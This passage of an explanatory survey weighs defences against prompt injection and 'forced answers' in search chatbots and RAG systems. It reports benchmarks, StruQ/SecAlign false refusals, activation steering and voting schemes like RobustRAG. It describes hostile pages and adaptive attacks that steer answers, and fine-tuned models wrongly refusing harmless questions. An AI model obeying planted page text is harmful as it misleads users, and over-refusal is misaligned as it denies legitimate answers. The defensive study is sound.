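Some defences against a forced answer make the search system less likely to retrieve the planted page, and others make the model less likely to follow it. A few limit how much one page can change the answer, even if it misleads the model. Any of these defences can also make ordinary answers worse, because the text that might mislead the model is the same kind of text the user wants it to read.

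### Filtering pages before retrieval

Filtering out a page before it reaches the model prevents it from changing the answer, whether it contains an instruction or a false statement. Search engines already do much of this filtering, and they filtered out most of the sites in the study of search spam.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) builds on this protection by treating a high search ranking as a sign of reliability, because an attacker who wants the top place has to beat spam defences that search companies have refined for more than twenty years. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) doesn't rely on rankings, since attackers can manipulate them too. Relying on rankings is safer for a query about cameras, which many established pages compete to answer, than for one about the BBC reporter's invented hot-dog championship, which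 had almost no competing pages.

*RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) presents two defences that change retrieval itself to counter poisoned pages, and derives a sufficient condition for one of them to be robust. However, filtering does little when the planted text is on a page that deserves to rank well, as with the footnote on the laboratory page that misled Bing Copilot and Perplexity in 2024.

### Marking retrieved text and training the model

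Once a page is in the context window, the developer can mark it as data, for example with delimiters. The developer can also repeat the original instructions at the end, though Ahmed and colleagues say this helps only modestly and does not address indirect injection. Marking the page adds almost no overhead, but the marks are just more tokens, and the experiments with role labels showed that a passage's style can outweigh its label.

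Ahmed and colleagues combine marking with other checks. Their framework screens what the user types, labels retrieved passages by origin, ranks them below the operator's policy, and checks the answer before delivering it. They tested it on 5,080 harmless and malicious samples with GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. The attack success rate fell from 71.4% to 11.3%, with a false positive rate of 4.8% and a median delay of 61 milliseconds.

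The 11.3% covers both direct and indirect attacks, and the researchers counted manipulated behaviour as a success only if the answer triggered a content-moderation flag. A recommendation for the blogger's harbour walk would not trigger one, so the figure is not an estimate for forced answers.

Training can make such marks more effective. OpenAI trains its models to prioritise instructions from higher-ranking sources. The published methods StruQ and SecAlign fine-tune a model (train it further) on examples of attacks and harmless prompts so that it learns to reject the attacks.

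Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, investigated what the fine-tuned models had learnt. In one test they put two harmless exam questions in the same prompt. The models refused at most 6% of the questions that came first, but the results for the second question were very different:

| Model | Result on the second question | No defence | StruQ | SecAlign |
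|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Refused | 4.0% | 90.0% | 34.0% |
| Llama 3 | Correct | 62.0% | 5.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | Refused | 2.3% | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Mistral | Correct | 48.6% | 19.1% | 3.8% |

Li and colleagues think the models learnt to treat whatever comes last in the prompt as suspect, a shortcut that works in training because attacks in the training data tend to come late. Adding a single word that is common in attacks raised false refusals by up to 50%, while adding a random technical word had no such effect. On subjects missing from the defence's training data, accuracy fell by up to 40%.

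The two-question test is somewhat unfair to StruQ and SecAlign, since an injection usually looks like an unexpected second task. Still, a search chatbot reads several pages in a row, and a model that discounts text late in its input might ignore the last page even if it is the museum's own.

In *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs*, Hermon, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured another drawback. In most tests, a model counts as secure if it doesn't obey the planted text, so the results don't show whether it treated the text as data or dropped it. Hermon and colleagues wrote test cases that distinguish the two. In one, the user asks for every university mentioned in a document, and a planted sentence asks which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted sentence answers "California", one that treats it as data includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford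 out.

They ran 1,168 such examples on 48 configurations of models, defences and reasoning settings, and no configuration scored well on both security and fidelity. Security is the share of cases in which the model didn't obey the planted text, and fidelity is the share in which it didn't ignore that text. Llama 3.3 70B scored 47.8% for security and 96.5% for fidelity without a defence. With SecAlign, its security rose to 99.3% but its fidelity fell to 71.0%. The planted sentences were fixed in advance, so even the 99.3% score is little evidence of security against an attacker who adapts.

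In the museum example, dropping the sentence about the harbour walk does no harm. But a model that suppresses anything resembling an instruction could also leave out a museum page's advice to book Sunday tickets online or use the side entrance. Hermon and colleagues conclude that the right balance depends on whether a hijacked answer or a missing sentence would be worse in a given application.

### Detecting planted instructions

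For detectors such as Anthropic's injection filter, false alarms are a bigger problem on the web than in most tests, because injections are very rare there (about one page in 124,000 in the Common Crawl study). Ahmed and colleagues report a false positive rate of 4.8% for their framework. At that rate, a detector would flag almost 6,000 harmless pages for every page with an injection.

If a chatbot read five pages per question and the errors were independent, the detector would remove at least one harmless page in about 22% of questions (1 − 0.952^5). A detector for web search therefore needs a much lower false positive rate, but lowering that rate by making the detector less sensitive normally causes it to miss more attacks.

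Ahmed and colleagues' review of earlier research reports that classifiers caught known attacks better than fixed rules did, but their performance dropped significantly on unfamiliar variations. According to Gavish, Google also uses fixed safeguards, such as asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up web addresses and restricting which tools can follow one another. These can stop an unwanted action or a dangerous link, but none of the three would stop a wrong opening time given in plain text.

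An attacker who can study a defence may find wording that gets past it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that attackers who adapted to published defences broke most of them.

### Steering internal activations

CounterSteer, the defence that Russinovich developed for agents, has no detector for an attacker to fool. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, h, called activations. Russinovich compared the activations in cases where a model followed a planted instruction with those in cases where it resisted. The average difference gives a direction, d, associated with treating text as an instruction. As the model reads text from its tools, the software subtracts a fixed amount of this direction from every token and rescales the result to its original length:

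h′ = |h| × (h − ασd) / |h − ασd|

Here σ is the typical spread of activations along d, and α sets the strength of the change. The software alters harmless and malicious text alike. It needs access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a closed model can't add it.

Russinovich tested CounterSteer on five open models. On examples not used to build the defence, it reduced the attack success rate from between 21% and 100% to between 0% and 17%, depending on the model and type of attack. An adaptive attacker's success rate fell from 67% to 17.5% on one model and from 73% to 18.8% on another. The models kept 93% to 100% of their performance on harmless tasks, but performance dropped more when they had to reason about the altered text, as a search chatbot often must.

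These tests measured unwanted actions, not forced answers. The attacks most like a forced answer changed a detail of a legitimate action. CounterSteer resisted only 13 of 18 of them, and fine-tuning with SecAlign was the only defence in Russinovich's tests that eliminated this manipulation. He could read the model's choice of detail from its activations when it wrote the detail, but not at the earlier points he examined. Changing how the model reads a page may therefore do little to prevent such attacks, and a forced answer, such as a false opening time, might get through in the same way.

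### Fixing the plan before reading the page

Most agents read a page and then decide what to do next, so text planted in the page can influence the decision. Some designs fix the possible actions before the agent reads the page. CaMeL (2025), as Piet and colleagues describe it, uses a privileged model and a quarantined model to keep control of the task separate from the data. An interpreter enforces rules on how the system may use that data.

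Piet and colleagues propose a similar approach for web agents, called compile-and-execute. Before the agent reads any page, a compiler turns the user's request into a program, using a trusted description of what the website can do. If a step requires interpreting text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must return a value in a fixed format.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the museum's Sunday hours and put them in a calendar. The program searches, fetches the pages, extracts an opening time and creates one calendar entry. A planted instruction can't make the program send an email, because it has no step for sending one. But if the museum opens at 1 pm, the blog can still list the opening time as 10 am, or instruct the quarantined model to return 10 am. The program checks only that the value is a time, so it enters 10 am in the calendar.

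A fixed plan cannot remove this weakness as long as the answer depends on the page. The chatbot's answer should change when the museum changes its hours, so anyone who controls all the text the program reads the hours from can control the answer.

A fixed plan can still make some answers harder to force. A field that accepts only a time cannot hold an advertisement for the harbour walk. The plan could also take the hours only from the museum's own site, so the blogger could not influence them. That works if the system knows the right source in advance, as it might for opening hours but not for an open question.

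Piet and colleagues acknowledge that planted text can still make the quarantined model return a wrong extraction, classification or summary, though it cannot add actions to the program. In one of their examples, finding a person's birthplace, the program is fixed but its output depends on the page's content. They leave ordinary misinformation to separate methods of verifying content.

Six annotators examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, to estimate how many have this weakness. They judged that a program written in advance could handle all of them, and that for 81% the program would need no language model while it ran. The other 19% would need one to interpret content, which leaves their results open to influence. Among the Wikipedia tasks, which are the closest to a search chatbot's work, 21 of 23 (91%) would need one. The overall figure of 81% is therefore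 too favourable for question answering.

Nobody ran an agent on the tasks. The annotators assumed that every site offered a complete, trusted interface for programs, but current sites fall well short of this. The existing interface of the benchmark's forum supports only 33% of its 129 tasks.

### Answering from each page separately

A system that has to rely on web pages can limit its reliance on any one of them. RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, divides the retrieved passages into groups, normally of one passage each. The model answers from each group separately, and the software combines the answers. A hostile page can corrupt the answer from its own group, but not the answers from the other groups. The method works the same way against planted instructions and falsehoods.

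For a multiple-choice question, the separate answers can vote. A hostile page can add one vote to a wrong answer but can't take a vote from the right one. If there are m hostile pages, the answer that leads among the genuine pages is certain to win when

votes for the leader − votes for the runner-up > m

where both counts include only genuine pages.

Suppose the system retrieves ten pages for the question about Sunday hours. The museum opens at 1 pm, and the attacker wants the answer to be 10 am. Some genuine pages don't give Sunday hours. The model answers "I don't know" from each of these, and the system doesn't count those answers in the vote.

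| Case | Genuine pages: 1 pm | Genuine pages: 10 am | Genuine pages: no answer | Hostile pages: 10 am | Final vote | Is 1 pm guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hostile page, many sources | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 to 2 | Yes, because 5 > 1 |
| Three hostile pages | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 4 | No, because 3 is not greater than 3 |
| One hostile page, one relevant source | 1 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 to 1 | No, because 1 is not greater than 1 |
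| Half the pages hostile | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 to 5 | No, because 5 is not greater than 5 |

If one of ten retrieved pages is hostile, it is outvoted when six genuine pages give the right time, but it ties the vote when only the museum's own site does. With a second hostile page, the wrong time would then win. The eight genuine pages with no answer don't count in the vote, so the number of retrieved pages matters less than how many of them answer the question.

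The vote also protects only against a limited number of hostile pages. It would still return the old hours if most of the genuine pages had copied an old timetable. Copying can also help an attacker. Several blogs repeated the BBC reporter's hot-dog claim, and a vote would have counted each as another source.

Voting is harder with free-text answers because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "1 pm" and "from one in the afternoon". Xiang and colleagues tried two solutions. One extracts keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and has the model write a final answer from them without seeing the pages. A keyword counts only once per answer, so a hostile page gains nothing by repeating it. With the researchers' settings for short answers, a keyword has to appear in at least two of ten answers. But if only two pages produce an answer, every keyword from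 either page is kept.

The other solution combines the answers while the model writes. For each possible next token, the software adds the probabilities the model assigns to it when reading each page separately. A probability can't exceed 1, so a single page can raise a token's total by at most 1.

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on pages retrieved through Google Search, with one hostile page among ten. They report certified accuracy, the share of questions for which they could prove that the answer would be correct whatever the hostile page contained. With Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B, certified accuracy was 69% to 71% on multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% on questions with short free-text answers. The proof holds even if the attacker knows the question, the model and the defence. When five of the ten pages were hostile, certified accuracy fell to zero.

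The results were better against the attacks the researchers tried. Without a defence, injections succeeded on up to 97% of short-answer questions, but with RobustRAG no tested attack succeeded on more than 15%. In one setting with Mistral, accuracy was 72% under the tested injection and certified accuracy was 38%, so a stronger attack with one hostile page might lower accuracy further, but not below 38% on those questions.

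RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system. When there was no attack, it usually reduced the accuracy of short answers only slightly. It is less suitable for questions that require facts from several pages, such as which of a city's museums opens earliest on Sundays. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones, but left that for future work.

### Keeping the pages that agree

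RobustRAG's keyword method loses much of the detail in the pages. ReliabilityRAG, by Shen and colleagues, uses the separate answers only to choose which pages to keep. A second model checks each pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages, so it would choose pages 1, 2 and 3 over pages 1, 2 and 5. The first model then writes the final answer from the full text of the chosen pages.

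If the contradiction checker never errs, this method keeps exactly the genuine pages whenever fewer than half of the retrieved pages are hostile. For an imperfect checker, the proof assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are hostile and limits how often the checker may err. Under those conditions, the probability of keeping a hostile page shrinks exponentially as the number of retrieved pages grows. The result holds only when that number is large enough, so it provides no certificate for a particular question when a chatbot reads ten pages.

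The experiments are more informative for small numbers of pages. Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini ten pages, one of which contained an injection, and had GPT-4o judge the answers:

| Task | System | No attack | Hostile page ranked first | Hostile page ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers (RealtimeQA), accuracy | No defence | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| | RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
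| Biographies, score out of 100 | No defence | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| | RobustRAG | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

ReliabilityRAG lost almost no quality when there was no attack, whereas RobustRAG lost about 20 points on biographies. The extra step was also fairly quick, raising the median time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds with Mistral 7B and ten pages.

The defence is weaker when the hostile page ranks first. In a version for 50 pages, which samples higher-ranked pages more often, the defence selected the hostile page for 61.4% of questions when it ranked first and 0.8% when it ranked last. An attack designed to get past the contradiction checker raised the rate for first-ranked pages to 72.4% but did not make the answers less accurate. Shen and colleagues tried only this adaptive attack and call for tests of others.

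They expect the checker to catch injections because a targeted answer should differ from what the genuine pages support. This is reasonable for a false opening time, but not for the blogger's original request. An answer that gives the correct hours and then mentions a harbour walk doesn't contradict the genuine pages, so the system could keep the blog and pass the full page, including the request, to the model. RobustRAG's keyword method would probably do better, because "harbour walk" would appear in only one of the separate answers.

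Open questions may have no consistent majority answer, for example when good sources disagree about which museum is most worth seeing. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method would then favour the view of the highest-ranked pages, even though a better answer might describe several views.

Later methods also limit the influence of outlying pages. *RAGSentinel* (2026) uses a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the others, to estimate what the genuine majority supports. A few distant points can shift this median only a limited amount. *PRA-RAG* (2026), which is aimed mainly at planted falsehoods, certifies an upper bound on how far poisoned passages can shift the meaning of the combined result. It also sets a minimum accuracy, because a system could otherwise get a low attack success rate by refusing to answer.

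### Can prompt injection be eliminated?

OpenAI and the NCSC both expect the problem to last. In December 2025, Fortune quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection, much like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes OpenAI's ongoing automated search for attacks on its browser agent, which is meant to let the company fix weaknesses before criminals use them. David C of the NCSC wrote that the risk "cannot be fully mitigated with a product or appliance", according to The Record.

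Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, offer a mathematical argument for this view. They ask how well any method could tell from a model's internal representations whether text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV)

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two sets of representations are. It is 0 if they are identically distributed and 1 if they never overlap. At 0.98, even the best method of telling them apart would be wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues conclude that a model which processes instructions and data in the same way cannot guarantee perfect protection by itself.

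For individual words, the overlap follows from the way ordinary models encode text. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the two sets overlap deeper in the model, where context affects the representation. The argument also doesn't show how often attacks would succeed, since a model could lack a perfect guarantee and still fail only once in a billion attempts.

The theorem exempts systems that enforce a separation, for example by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate networks or by letting software outside the model authorise actions. Compile-and-execute takes the second approach, so its guarantee about actions can hold even if the model itself will always be vulnerable. Enforcing the separation makes a system less flexible. David C mentions one proposed solution whose author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

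Forced answers are harder to rule out than unwanted actions. Pant and colleagues' security requirement covers decisions such as whether to refuse a request or use a tool, but not the content of an answer. They note that blocking all influence from untrusted text would prevent ordinary question answering.

The provable limits on forced answers depend on having enough good sources. Xiang and colleagues point out that if useful genuine pages don't outnumber hostile ones, even a person couldn't answer accurately from the pages alone. A vote can guarantee that one hostile page won't change the answer when several independent sites give the museum's hours, but if only the museum's own site gives them, the system has to know which site to trust.
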